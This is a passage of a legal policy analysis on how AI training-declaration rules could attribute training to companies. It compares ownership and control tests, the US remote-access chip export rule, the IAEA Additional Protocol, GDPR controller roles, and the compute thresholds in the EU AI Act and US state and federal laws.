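Press reports that month named Google and OpenAI among the customers leaving Scale. Their fear of exposing their orders to Meta was reasonable whether or not Meta controlled Scale, because an investor can learn a good deal about a company without controlling it. By January 2026 Kourabi and Patel were describing Scale as "mostly absorbed by Meta". Meta, however, accounts for its stake as an investment that does not give it significant influence over Scale's operations, and significant influence is a lower standard than control.

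The table gives the likely result of each test if that test applied to Meta and Scale. The last column covers a vendor that makes 90% of its sales to one AI developer that owns none of its shares.

| Test | What decides it | Meta and Scale | Vendor with one main customer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Affiliates rule | Ownership of 50% or more | Not covered, by one percentage point | Not covered |
| Securities definition | Power to direct management and policies, from any source | Uncertain | Usually no control |
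| Investment Company Act | More than 25% of the votes, unless evidence shows otherwise | Presumption of no control | Presumption of no control |
| Bank Holding Company Act | 25% of a class of voting shares, or a controlling influence | Conflicting presumptions | No control unless the customer also manages the vendor |
| IFRS 10 | Power, variable returns and a link between them | Returns, but no clear power | No control |
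| EU competition law | Decisive influence that the parent actually exercised | The Commission would need proof | Probably none |
| Current outbound rules | More than 50% of shareholder or board votes, if the company is foreign | No control | No control |
| *Bestfoods* | Who directed the activity itself | Depends on the project | Depends on the project |

The two banking presumptions conflict because Meta owns nearly half of Scale but has no votes. The Act presumes that Meta does not control Scale because it has no votes, while the regulations presume that it does because it holds more than a third of the equity. The Federal Reserve would have to examine the rest of the relationship. Counting nonvoting equity seems sensible, since an investor that has paid $14.35 billion for such a large stake has some leverage over the company.

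Under the securities definition, whether Meta controls Scale would depend on their contracts. Large customers often negotiate priority access, so that alone doesn't give Meta power over Scale's management. A right to veto Scale's budget, its chief executive or its other customers would be much stronger evidence. Wang has one vote on Scale's board. Under the reasoning in *Bestfoods*, a court would presume that someone in Wang's position acts for Scale at its board meetings, though the presumption would weaken if that person backed a decision that cost Scale money and helped only Meta.

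For a training declaration, the *Bestfoods* approach would apply to each project separately. If Meta's researchers specified a set of environments, corrected the graders and decided when the work was good enough, Meta would be running that project even though it couldn't elect any directors. If Scale made a standard dataset and sold it to several developers, the work wouldn't count as Meta's, despite Meta's 49% stake.

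### A vendor with one customer

Many environment companies have so few customers that a single one can dominate them. Suppose Birch has 15 employees and makes 90% of its sales to Alder, which owns none of its shares. If Alder stopped buying, Birch would probably close within months, so Birch is likely to do what Alder asks.

Under the usual control tests, Alder still wouldn't control Birch. Under IFRS 10, a supplier's dependence on its main customer does not give the customer power over the supplier unless the customer has other rights. The bank regulations count business between two companies only if one also holds at least 5% of the other's votes. Under the securities definition, a contract can create control without any shares, but an ordinary supply contract covers what Birch must deliver and leaves Birch's managers to run the company. Alder would need more, such as a right to choose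 Birch's managers or approve its other customers. EU competition law sometimes treats an agent as part of the business it works for, mainly when the agent takes no real commercial risk. Birch pays its own programmers and may lose money on a contract, so it probably wouldn't qualify.

The current outbound rules contain the closest thing to a test of dependence. According to O'Melveny, a company can fall under the rules if more than 50% of one of several financial measures comes from a covered Chinese company and it also has a stake, a board seat or contractual power in that company. The dependent company holds the stake or power in that test, but an attribution rule for AI training could reverse the roles. It could cover a vendor that made more than half of its sales to one developer, if the developer also had shares in the vendor, a seat on its board or a right to direct its work.

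Revenue share is an awkward basis for such a rule because it changes quickly. If Birch found a second customer as large as Alder, Alder's share of its sales would drop from 90% to about 47%, perhaps halfway through a training run, even though Birch's work for Alder might not change. Birch's dependence on Alder is better evidence of what Alder could demand than of what work Birch did. A customer that buys 90% of a vendor's output can usually get a contract clause giving it the training logs, so a regulator would have little reason to accept that Alder couldn't get them.

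### Certainty or accuracy

When a rule uses a fixed percentage, a company knows whether the rule covers it, and also how to avoid being covered. Control tests are harder to avoid but take time to apply. The government sued CPC in 1989 over a plant that CPC had sold 17 years earlier, and in 1998 the Supreme Court sent the case back because nobody had yet examined the right facts. A dispute that long over an AI model would continue for years after the model had gone out of use.

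Delaware judges have disagreed about this trade-off for two decades. Some considered votes, offices, contracts and past dealings together, and found control at fairly low shareholdings. Others focused on voting power and whether the shareholder dominated the board. This second approach let judges dismiss weak lawsuits before trial, which mattered to critics who thought shareholders sued too often. In 2025, after two decisions against Elon Musk, the state passed a law preventing anyone with less than a third of the votes from counting as a controlling stockholder.

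Laster defends the first approach and includes his own judgments among the examples, so his history is partly an argument for his side. Still, the statutes he surveys mostly define control broadly. He left out tax law, which requires a fixed 80% ownership link before companies can file a joint return, because tax law is meant to protect revenue, not to find out who was really in charge. That distinction is fair, but leaving out tax law limits what the survey can show. With a training declaration, the regulator wants to know who directed the training but also needs a rule that thousands of companies can apply without a trial.

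The Federal Reserve has tried to combine case-by-case judgment with predictable rules. Under the procedure in the Code of Federal Regulations (2023), the Board can hold a hearing on whether a controlling influence exists, issue a final order, and require the company to end the relationship or apply for permission to keep it. The Board later turned its precedents into the combinations of votes and business ties described above to make the results easier to predict. According to a legal analysis on JD Supra, the clearer thresholds are welcome, but banks will probably keep consulting the Board's staff about difficult cases.

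Wrongly finding control would probably do less harm in a declaration regime than in banking or export control. If the Federal Reserve makes this mistake, an investor may have to sell its shares, and if BIS's rule covers the wrong company, exporters lose a customer. If a regulator wrongly presumed that Alder controlled Birch, Alder would have to collect some records and explain the relationship, so a low threshold is easier to justify. A presumption of control at 25% of all equity, voting or non-voting, would have covered Meta's stake in Scale, and Meta could have responded by disclosing its contractual rights. A buyer could still avoid the presumption by buying only 24%, but the regulator could then prove control from other evidence, which it could not do under a rule with only a fixed threshold.

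## Can a rule follow the work done for a company instead of its shares?

Birch can train Alder's model under an ordinary contract, with no shares or board seats linking the two companies. An ownership test misses that arrangement, and a control test usually does too. An on-behalf-of test attributes work to the party it was done for, whoever owns the firm that did it. A US export rule on rented computing power, an international agreement on nuclear inspections, and the EU's data protection law already contain tests of this kind, but none requires anyone to declare AI training.

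### Computing power "to or for" a Chinese company

Since November 2023 the United States has required a licence to ship advanced chips to companies headquartered in China and certain other countries. BIS confirmed in May 2026 that this includes their subsidiaries abroad, according to Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements* (2026). But a Chinese developer could still rent the same chips in a Malaysian data centre. The law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) recounts that BIS advised in 2009 and 2014 that export rules did not cover the supply of computing capacity over a network, where the customer uses the chips without receiving them. ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026) describes one such supplier, Megaspeed of Singapore, which serves Chinese companies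 from data centres in Southeast Asia. US authorities also suspect it of diverting chips to China.

BIS's rule *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) took effect on 19 November as section 744.24 of the export regulations. Anyone exporting or transferring advanced chips needs a licence if they know the chips will go to a data centre providing "direct or indirect access to a significant volume of computing power to or for" a covered company. A company is covered if it or its ultimate parent has its headquarters in Macau or in a country under a US arms embargo, such as China or Iran. BIS decides applications case by case.

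The rule therefore combines two tests. It identifies the customer by headquarters and ownership, but it covers the data centre for serving that customer, whoever the data centre's shareholders are.

The word "for" probably extends the rule to computing power that a contractor uses on a company's behalf. Suppose a Chinese developer hires an independent firm in Singapore to train a model, and the firm rents chips from a data centre. The developer never logs in, but the data centre is arguably still providing computing power "for" it, so the licence requirement would apply. If the rule covered only computing power provided "to" a Chinese company, the company could easily avoid it by hiring a contractor. The rule is too new for anyone to have tested this reading.

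#### The threshold

According to Morrison Foerster, "significant" means more than 12,000,000 units of aggregate total processing performance, or TPP. A chip's TPP is its peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in the numbers it works on. NVIDIA's H100 can do about 1,979 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers, so its TPP is 1,979 × 8, or about 15,800. It would take about 760 H100s to reach the threshold, or about 330 of the newer B200s, which have a TPP of roughly 36,000 each.

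This cluster is small by the leading developers' standards but large for some agentic training. If the chips were similar and the work divided perfectly, the cluster could train Shen and colleagues' coding agent in about 75 minutes, so a customer could train a similar agent every day and stay well below the threshold.

BIS adds up a customer's access across "linked data centres", which are sites networked to share resources, balance workloads and copy data as a single whole, so an operator can't avoid the rule by splitting the customer's chips between two of them. Morrison Foerster suggests that operators with several sites consider separating the computing that serves Chinese customers from the rest. BIS doesn't seem to add up access across sites that aren't networked together. If a Chinese developer rented 500 H100s from each of three unconnected operators, no operator would appear to pass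 the threshold, although the developer would have 1,500 chips. Splitting chips this way would be inconvenient for training one large model, which needs fast connections between chips, but it would matter much less for recording an agent at work, because each attempt can run separately.

#### Changes of use and the recommender exception

The rule also applies when a data centre's customers change later. If an operator buys chips to serve Korean companies and two years later gives a Chinese company access above the threshold, the owner, the operator or whoever makes the transfer needs a licence at that point, even if they had nothing to do with the original sale. Data centres that already served covered companies have 90 days from the effective date, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence or "face future export restrictions".

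The licence requirement does not apply to commercial recommender systems, the programs that choose which products or videos to show people, because BIS considers them less of a threat to national security. But a social media company can use the same chips to recommend videos and then to train an agent. The cloud company renting out the chips would probably have to rely on the customer's description of the work. A training declaration that covered agents but exempted tools would have the same weakness if it relied on the cloud company to tell them apart.

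#### What the supplier must know

Under the affiliates rule, an exporter could break the law without knowing that a customer had a listed owner. The remote-access rule depends on knowledge, which under the export regulations includes awareness of a high probability that something is true. BIS can infer knowledge when a company deliberately avoids finding out. BIS also expects data centres and chip exporters to investigate their customers' direct and indirect owners.

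The operator must find out both who owns the customer and who the customer is working for. The second is harder, because the Singapore contractor's share register won't show it.

#### Objections

Lawyers and industry analysts have questioned how far BIS's powers extend, how it made the rule and what the rule will do. IAPS's policy brief *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)* argues that existing controls do not clearly cover chips rented through the cloud, and that Congress should settle the matter. Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* (2026) reports that the House passed a bill to do so on 12 January. The Senate has not passed it. Carnegie Endowment (2026) found that industry groups and foreign governments were wary of such broad power over an international service.

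BIS avoided part of this problem by regulating the movement of chips into a data centre instead of the rental itself. Wiley reads the rule as narrowing the 2009 position considerably without entirely overturning it. Morrison Foerster calls BIS's assertions about the legal status of earlier Chinese use of foreign data centres "significant but contestable".

BIS issued the rule without first inviting comments, according to *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026). The public has until 19 January 2027 to respond, and Morrison Foerster encourages companies to comment on the threshold and the method of adding up sites. According to BIS's press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the Treasury and the National Security Council drafted the rule. A Council on Foreign Relations fellow quoted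 in *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) said they had never seen that happen before.

Four days before BIS announced the rule, Patel, Doug and colleagues (2026) supported some restrictions on China in *Nvidia and the World Without Jensen* but warned that badly designed ones would damage American interests. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) reported that by 4 December data centre operators with Chinese tenants were trying to sell their NVIDIA chips and banks had put related loans on hold. It is hard to say how much of this the remote-access test caused, because the same rule introduced licences for chip shipments to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, and investigators were already examining Megaspeed.

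Nanos and colleagues also point out that Chinese companies can legally build data centres in the United States and use them from abroad. Export rules have trouble covering this because chips that stay in the country are not exports. A training declaration requirement could avoid this gap by applying to training wherever the chips are.

### Nuclear research on behalf of a state

The International Atomic Energy Agency checks that states without nuclear weapons do not divert nuclear material to make them. Until the 1990s, its inspectors concentrated on the material that states had declared and the places where they kept it. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors discovered that Iraq had been secretly working on several ways to enrich uranium, including centrifuges that German engineers had helped with. Some of this work took place at Tuwaitha, in buildings the inspectors had not entered even though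 they had visited the site regularly.

Iraq had broken its agreement with the IAEA by enriching uranium in secret, but the agreement itself allowed a state to design a centrifuge and test its parts without telling the IAEA, as long as it did not put uranium in them. The IAEA's board responded in 1997 by approving a model Additional Protocol, which each state can choose to adopt. Under Article 2.a.(i), a state that adopts it must give the IAEA a description and the location of any research on the nuclear fuel cycle that involves no nuclear material if the research is "funded, specifically authorized or controlled by, or carried out on behalf of" the state. The duty covers such work "anywhere", so a government cannot avoid it by paying a laboratory abroad.

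Any one of these links is enough. A government that gives a university a grant has funded the work even if it doesn't control it. A state would have to declare research it controlled even if a state-owned company paid for it from its own profits. The word "specifically" narrows the authorisation test. Presumably, a permit for a particular enrichment project would count, but a company's general permission to do business would not. The Protocol also leaves out basic science and fields such as nuclear medicine.

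Applied to AI, this wording would cover Alder's contract with Birch on at least two grounds, because Alder funds the training and Birch does it on Alder's behalf. Under the same wording, if the money Meta paid for its stake in Scale AI supports Scale's research in general, Meta has arguably funded all of that research. A drafter could avoid that result by limiting "funded" to money for a particular project, but an investor could then exploit the limit by calling a project payment a general investment.

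#### Private research

A separate clause, Article 2.b.(i), covers private research with no such link to the state. It applies only to the most sensitive subjects, such as enrichment and reprocessing, and only within the state's own territory. A government must report its own projects wherever they are, but for this private research it need only "make every reasonable effort" to provide the information.

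This division suits a declaration well, because the duty is heaviest where the information is easiest to get. Its weakness is that a government can pass a law making private laboratories report to it, but Alder cannot do that to Birch. Alder has only the rights in its contracts, and none against a firm with which it has no contract.

#### How well the Protocol works

More than 140 states have brought an Additional Protocol into force. South Korea did so in February 2004. That summer, while preparing its first declaration, it found that scientists at a state nuclear institute had used lasers in 2000 to produce about 200 milligrams of enriched uranium. The enrichment averaged 10% and peaked at 77%. The government said it had not known about the experiments. It reported them to the IAEA, which criticised the earlier failure to report but did not refer the case to the UN Security Council.

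South Korea should have declared the experiments under its older agreement anyway, because they used uranium. The case is therefore better evidence for requiring an organisation to compile a list than for the attribution wording. In Alder's case, a duty to declare all the work it funded would oblige its head office to ask what its research teams had bought, which some AI companies apparently don't know.

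The Protocol has been least useful for the states under most suspicion, because states may decline it. Syria had not adopted it when it built a facility that Israel bombed in 2007 and that the IAEA later judged was very likely a reactor. Iran applied the Protocol voluntarily from 2003 to 2006 and from 2016 to 2021, but stopped both times. There is also little public evidence about how the words "on behalf of" are applied in disputed cases, since the IAEA keeps states' declarations confidential.

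A contractor may not know whose work it is doing. In 2003 American and European authorities stopped a ship carrying centrifuge parts to Libya. A Malaysian engineering firm had made the parts for a Dubai company that belonged to the Pakistani scientist A.Q. Khan's smuggling network, and the firm said it had thought they were for the oil and gas industry. If that is true, a duty to report work done on Libya's behalf would not have produced a report from the factory, because only the customer and the middlemen knew enough to make one. Birch knows whose work it is doing when Alder sends it weights to train, but it may not know when an intermediary orders coding tasks without naming a client.

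### Controllers and processors in EU data protection law

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, contains the most developed of these tests. It concerns personal data, meaning information about identifiable people. Whoever "determines the purposes and means" of using the data is the controller, and a company that handles the data on the controller's behalf is a processor. If an employer hires a firm to run its payroll, the employer is normally the controller and the firm is the processor, even if only the firm's staff ever open the files.

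Article 28 requires a written contract between the controller and the processor. The processor may act only on the controller's documented instructions and must give the controller the information needed to show compliance, including through audits. It also needs the controller's written authorisation to hire a subcontractor, must pass on the same duties, and remains liable to the controller if the subcontractor fails to meet them. Such a chain already exists in the market for training data, where Deeptune's software reached AI developers through Mercor. Under a similar rule, an AI developer would have had to approve Deeptune's part in any work Mercor did on the developer's behalf.

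Instructions rarely cover everything, so regulators have had to decide how much a processor may choose for itself. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national regulators, distinguishes "essential" from "non-essential" means in its 2021 guidelines. The controller must decide the essential means, such as which data to use, how long to keep it and who may see it. A processor may decide non-essential ones, such as the software and the details of security. In agentic training, the starting model, tasks and rewards look essential, while the choice of chips does not.

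By that standard, Fireworks was something like a processor for Composer 2, because it generated the model's actions while Cursor chose the tasks and rewards. Moonshot would have been a separate controller of Kimi's earlier training, because it had trained Kimi for its own purposes. Birch is harder to classify if Alder sets a target and lets Birch choose the rewards. Under the GDPR, a processor that itself decides the purposes and means of its work counts as a controller for that work, so Alder and Birch would probably be joint controllers, and each would be responsible for the training.

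The labels in a contract don't determine whether a company is a controller or a processor. SWIFT, the Belgian network that carries messages between banks, had presented itself as a processor. In 2006 European regulators found that it was a controller, partly because it had decided on its own how to respond when the US Treasury demanded data.

#### Joint control in the courts

The EU's Court of Justice has interpreted joint control of data broadly. In *Wirtschaftsakademie* (2018), it held that a German training company shared control with Facebook over data about visitors to the company's Facebook page. The company received only anonymous statistics, but it had chosen which kinds of visitor they should describe. The same year, the court held that the Jehovah's Witnesses community could be a joint controller of data in notes its members took while preaching door to door, because it had organised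 and encouraged the preaching, even if it had not seen the notes or given written instructions.

A Lithuanian case decided in December 2023 is the closest to outsourced training. In spring 2020 the country's public health centre asked a company to build an app to monitor people exposed to COVID-19. The centre sent the company comments on matters such as the questions the app should ask. The company released the app, but funding fell through and the centre never signed a contract or bought the app. The data protection authority fined the centre €12,000. The Court of Justice held that an organisation in this position can be a controller if it took part in deciding the app's purposes and means, unless it had expressly objected to the app's release.

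Alder could do the equivalent by sending Birch a detailed specification without signing anything, waiting for Birch to build the environments, and then buying them as if they were an ordinary product. On the Lithuanian reasoning, the missing contract would not help Alder. In 2024 the court applied similar logic to a body that only sets standards. It held that IAB Europe, an advertising association, could be a joint controller because it had imposed a system for recording people's consent to advertising. Kourabi and Patel believe that Anthropic makes vendors follow set technical frameworks. If they are right, a court that followed this approach might attribute some of those vendors' work to Anthropic, depending on whether a framework shaped what models learned or only fixed the file format.

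The court has also limited joint control to the stages in which a party takes part. Fashion ID, an online clothes shop, had put Facebook's "Like" button on its website. The shop shared responsibility for collecting visitors' data and sending it to Facebook, but not for what Facebook did with the data later. This is a useful precedent for a training run involving several companies, since each could be held responsible for its own stage but not for the others.

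Advocate General Bobek, an adviser to the court, warned in the Fashion ID case that making everyone responsible could mean nobody is responsible in practice. The court's stage-by-stage approach answers part of this objection, but the rest is still serious because joint controllers may agree between themselves who does what, and a weak partner might sign whatever the strong one offers.

Large suppliers cause a similar problem for the duty to give instructions. In March 2024 the regulator for the EU's own institutions found that the European Commission had not specified clearly enough what data Microsoft could collect through its office software, or why. The Commission fixed the problems to the regulator's satisfaction by July 2025. Even an institution of that size failed to instruct its supplier properly, so a small company that trains a model on Amazon's platform will probably accept Amazon's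 standard terms and learn only what Amazon chooses to tell it.

### A product made for nobody in particular

These tests work best when a customer orders a job before the contractor starts, but vendors also sell finished products. The table applies each law's wording by analogy to four kinds of work Birch might do, with Alder in place of the Chinese company, the state or the controller.

| Birch's work | "To or for" | Additional Protocol wording | GDPR roles |
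|---|---|---|---|
| Trains Alder's weights under contract | For Alder | Alder funded it, and Birch did it on Alder's behalf | Alder is controller, and Birch is processor or joint controller |
| Builds environments to Alder's specification | For Alder, if Birch uses enough computing power | Same result | Alder is controller, at least jointly |
| Makes recordings on its own initiative, then sells them only to Alder | Probably not for Alder when Birch made them | Probably not, unless Alder paid in advance | Birch controls the making, and Alder its own use |
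| Makes one dataset and sells it to five developers | For no one in particular | Not attributed to any buyer | Birch controls the making, and each buyer its own use |

The last result seems right. If five developers each had to declare the work behind the same dataset, the regulator would get five accounts of work that none of them had directed. The recordings sold only to Alder are a harder case. Exclusivity makes them valuable to Alder in the same way as custom work, but Birch decided to make them and took the risk that nobody would buy them. An on-behalf-of test depends on what the parties intended when the work began, which a later sale can't change.

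Alder could take advantage of this by describing what it wants in conversation and leaving Birch to make it "on its own initiative". But to get the difficulty right, Birch would need to try the tasks on a model about as strong as Alder's. If Alder lent Birch a model for this, or sent back its own model's success rates before delivery, that would be evidence that Birch was working for Alder. A small vendor would also hesitate to spend months on a product for a single buyer without some promise of payment. Standard coding tasks are much less risky for the vendor, because other developers would buy them.

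The laws also differ in who must find out the facts. Under the export rule, the supplier must find out whom it is serving. Under the Protocol, the duty falls on the state that benefits from the work, which at least knows what it paid for. Under the GDPR, the controller must obtain information from the processor, and the processor must also keep its own records. The GDPR's arrangement suits agentic training best, because neither Alder nor Birch has all the facts. But it works only after someone has decided that Birch is a processor, and a vendor selling a finished product is not one.

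The Protocol lists particular manufacturing activities, such as making centrifuge rotor tubes, and requires the state to declare every site that does them, whoever the customer is. It uses this list instead of the on-behalf-of test for goods that anyone might buy. A similar rule would require Birch to report producing agent trajectories even before it had a buyer. The nuclear list is practical because few factories make rotor tubes and the tubes have almost no other use, whereas code repositories with tests are common and have many other uses.

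## How do current AI laws decide whose training it is?

The attribution tests described so far come from other fields, but AI laws contain some of their own, mostly as a by-product. Their drafters wanted to cover only the largest models, so they set thresholds based on the number of arithmetic operations used in training. Applying those thresholds requires a rule about whose operations to count.

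Suppose Alder trains a base model with 8 × 10²⁵ operations. Its wholly owned subsidiary, Birch, then gives the model agentic training with another 3 × 10²⁵, and Alder releases the result under its own name. The total is 1.1 × 10²⁶, which is 10% above the 10²⁶ threshold in the American state laws. Alder's own computation is only 80% of that threshold, and Birch's is 30%. The EU's main threshold is ten times lower, and each company's computation exceeds it alone.

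### The EU adds up the computation behind a model

The EU's AI Act places duties on the "provider" of a general-purpose model, one that can do many different tasks. Article 3 defines a provider as a person or organisation that develops such a model, or has one developed, and places it on the market under its own name or trademark. The second option is an on-behalf-of test. If Alder has Birch train a model and sells it under Alder's name, Alder is the provider, whether or not it owns any of Birch.

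The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) confirm this with an example in which one company develops a model for another. They also say that a model's life begins with its large pre-training run, and they count later development "by the provider or on behalf of the provider" as part of the same model. Birch's work for Alder therefore counts as part of Alder's model. The guidelines explain how the Commission will apply the Act, but only the Court of Justice can give a binding interpretation.

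The Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if the total computation used to train it exceeds 10²⁵ operations. The provider then has extra duties on testing, security and incident reporting. The total covers all of the model's training, so moving a stage to another company doesn't reduce it. Recital 111, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, includes pre-training, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning in the total, without limiting these to the provider's own activities. Read literally, it would also include the computation Birch used to record its agent's trajectories, if Alder then trained on them.

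In the example, Alder passed the EU threshold during its own base training and had to notify the Commission then. Birch's contribution doesn't move the model into a stricter category, but Alder must cover it in the model's technical documentation.

#### When a modifier becomes a provider

Now suppose Birch is independent, takes Alder's released model, trains it for its own purposes and sells the agent under its own name. The guidelines call Birch a downstream modifier. It becomes the provider of a new model if its modification is large enough, and the indicative threshold is more than a third of the computation used to train the original model. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a law firm's comparison of the draft and final guidelines, notes that this test applies only to downstream companies, and that further training by the original provider never creates a new model.

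Birch used 3 × 10²⁵ operations, or 37.5% of Alder's computation. This is more than a third (about 2.7 × 10²⁵), so Birch becomes a provider. A modifier's duties to document its work and summarise its training data normally cover only the modification. But according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models*, a company that exceeds the one-third threshold by modifying a systemic-risk model must meet all the systemic-risk duties and notify the Commission.

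If Birch can't reasonably be expected to know or estimate how much computation Alder used, the guidelines set the threshold for a systemic-risk model at a third of 10²⁵ operations, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴. Birch used about nine times that much. For any starting model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, this fallback is lower than a third of the true figure, so a company that doesn't know the figure faces a stricter test.

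Cursor's Composer 2 would exceed the one-third threshold ninefold, because Cursor added three times the computing power used to train Kimi K2.5. If Cursor places Composer 2 on the EU market, it would probably count under the test as the provider of a new model, while Moonshot remains the provider of Kimi.

The test works less well for agentic training that uses little computation. If Birch had used 2.5 × 10²⁵ operations, it would have been at 31% of the original model's training computation and probably not a provider. Two independent companies could also train the model in turn, each using 1.5 × 10²⁵ operations. The first would be at 19% of the original and the second at 16% of the model it received, so neither would reach the threshold, although together they would have done as much training as Birch actually did. Shen and colleagues' $2,000 coding agent shows how little computation training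 by imitation can take.

A company below the one-third threshold could still count as a provider. Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline* explains that the underlying test is whether the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Training a question-answering model to work alone for hours arguably does, so the Commission could treat even a small agentic run as creating a new model. But companies will naturally plan around the threshold. If the Commission relies on it too, no provider has to document the agentic training, because Alder's duties cover the original model and Birch isn't a provider.

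### California adds up a developer's computation

California's SB 53, passed in 2025, took effect in January 2026. According to Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI*, the law defines a "frontier developer" as anyone who has trained, or initiated the training of, a model using more than 10²⁶ operations. Most duties apply only to "large" frontier developers, which together with their affiliates had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year.

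The count of operations includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification that "the developer applies to a preceding foundation model" (a broadly trained model that can be adapted to many tasks). Agentic training by the developer therefore counts in full.

The revenue test includes affiliates, but the computing test doesn't mention them. The statute, as reproduced in ETO AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), defines affiliates by direct or indirect control, much as US securities law does. It doesn't define control, so the disputes over minority stakes would arise here too. If Alder had revenue of $300 million last year and Birch had $250 million, Alder would meet the revenue test with their combined $550 million. The computing test has no similar rule for adding Birch's operations to Alder's. When lawmakers include affiliates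 in one definition and leave them out of another nearby, courts usually assume the omission was deliberate.

This omission matters because the definition of a frontier developer covers a person who "has used, or intends to use" enough computing power to meet the threshold. Alder used 8 × 10²⁵ operations and Birch used 3 × 10²⁵. On the most natural reading, the model is above the threshold but neither company is a frontier developer, so neither owes California a report. Alder would have owed one if it had done both stages itself.

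Alder could still be covered under either of two arguments, though the statute doesn't settle them. First, Alder ordered Birch's run and so arguably "initiated" it, although the word seems intended for a developer whose own run is unfinished. Second, a court could find that Alder used Birch's computing power by directing and paying for the work. This second argument would apply equally to an independent contractor.

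One could also argue that Birch is covered. Birch applied reinforcement learning to a preceding model, and the count includes "the original training run", which was Alder's. On that reading, Birch's total is 1.1 × 10²⁶. But by the same reasoning, a student who spent $2,000 adapting a released model that had already passed 10²⁶ would be a frontier developer. The words "has used" seem intended to avoid that result.

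The gap is narrow for now. If agentic training adds three-eighths to the base model's computation, as in the example, splitting the work matters only for base models trained with between about 7.3 × 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ operations. A smaller base model stays below the threshold even after Birch's training, and a developer that uses more than 10²⁶ operations on the base model is covered before Birch starts. The gap would widen if agentic training took a larger share of the total.

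California previously considered a separate threshold for modifiers. SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in September 2024, would have covered a fine-tuned model if the fine-tuning took at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations, exactly the amount Birch used, and cost more than $10 million. But the starting model also had to be above 10²⁶ operations, so the bill would not have covered Birch's work on Alder's model.

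SB 53 requires the state's Department of Technology to review the definitions every year and recommend changes to the legislature, with the first recommendations due by 1 January 2027. Adding "together with its affiliates" to the computing test would bring in Alder and its subsidiary, but not independent contractors.

### New York's amended law

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on the same day. Governor Kathy Hochul signed a first version in December 2025 on condition that the legislature amend it, and signed the amendment on 27 March 2026. The amendment, as published by the New York State Senate, repeals the original article and replaces it with a new one. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) finds that the new version closely follows California's law, with a few important differences.

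The original version of New York's AI safety law covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations at a computing cost above $100 million. It also covered any model distilled from one of these if the distillation cost more than $5 million in computing. That clause would have applied to some developers that train on another company's trajectories. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations* (2026) reports that the final version adopts California's definition of which models are covered, and that definition has no clause on distillation.

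*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, by the law firm Wiley, reports that the act now defines a frontier developer as a person who has trained a frontier model. In the example, Alder and Birch have each trained part of one. If the courts give New York's wording the most natural reading of California's, neither company has crossed the threshold by itself.

The governor's memo on the first version does distinguish affiliates from outsiders. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) reproduces a passage that lets the original developer describe the limits of its knowledge when it reports an incident involving a model that an "unaffiliated third party" has modified. The memo has no such allowance for modifications by a subsidiary, presumably because a parent can find out what its subsidiary did. This use of affiliation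 is sensible because it affects how much a developer must know without determining whose training it was. But the passage applies only after an incident, so it wouldn't make Alder report Birch's training beforehand.

Illinois has also enacted a law on frontier AI, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a comparison of the three states' laws.

### The federal bills

In September 2024, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) proposed that American companies report every quarter on training runs above 10²⁶ operations that they had under way or planned for the next six months. The proposal depended on an executive order that President Trump revoked in January 2025, and BIS never finalized it.

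Congress has three proposals, the FRONTIER, MONITOR and SAFE AI Acts. None is law, and any that this Congress hasn't passed when its term ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse, so sponsors would have to reintroduce it.

#### FRONTIER

Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced the first version of the FRONTIER Act in July 2026 and led it with Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. Trahan has since put forward a revised version without Obernolte's formal support. The July text (U.S. House of Representatives, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026) takes much of its wording from California law, including the threshold of 10²⁶ and the words "the developer applies". It defines a frontier developer as an entity that has trained, or initiated the training of, a frontier model "using a quantity of computing power" that meets the threshold.

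This leaves out California's phrase about what the person "has used", which makes it a little easier to argue that Birch counts. Birch did train a model whose total computation exceeds the threshold, and the bill includes the original run in that total. But the bill doesn't specify whether Birch may treat Alder's run as part of its own training, or whether Alder must add Birch's, so the answer is uncertain, as it is in California.

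The definition of an affiliate appears to contain a drafting mistake. It covers an entity that controls another "through an intermediary", is controlled through one, or is under common control through one. California's definition also covers direct control. If Alder owns Birch directly, there is no intermediary, so the definition, read literally, excludes the simplest kind of subsidiary. A court would probably try to avoid this result, but the sponsors could fix the definition with one word.

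Affiliates again count only toward a company's size. A frontier developer is "large" if it and its affiliates together had more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over 36 months. The thresholds for "very large" are $5 billion and $10 billion. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the July bill, explains that every frontier developer would have to produce transparency and incident reports, while large ones would also have to register, publish a safety framework and pay for an annual independent audit.

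The spending test partly accounts for outsourcing. It counts amounts "paid or incurred" for development, training, fine-tuning and evaluation, so if Alder pays an independent contractor $200 million to train an agent, the money counts as Alder's AI spending. A developer couldn't reduce its size category by hiring others to do the work. This moves partway towards regulating companies instead of models, but the test applies only to companies that are already frontier developers, and the contractor's operations may not count towards that status. The definitions don't mention payments within a corporate group, so the test could count the same training twice, once when Alder pays Birch and again when Birch pays for chips.

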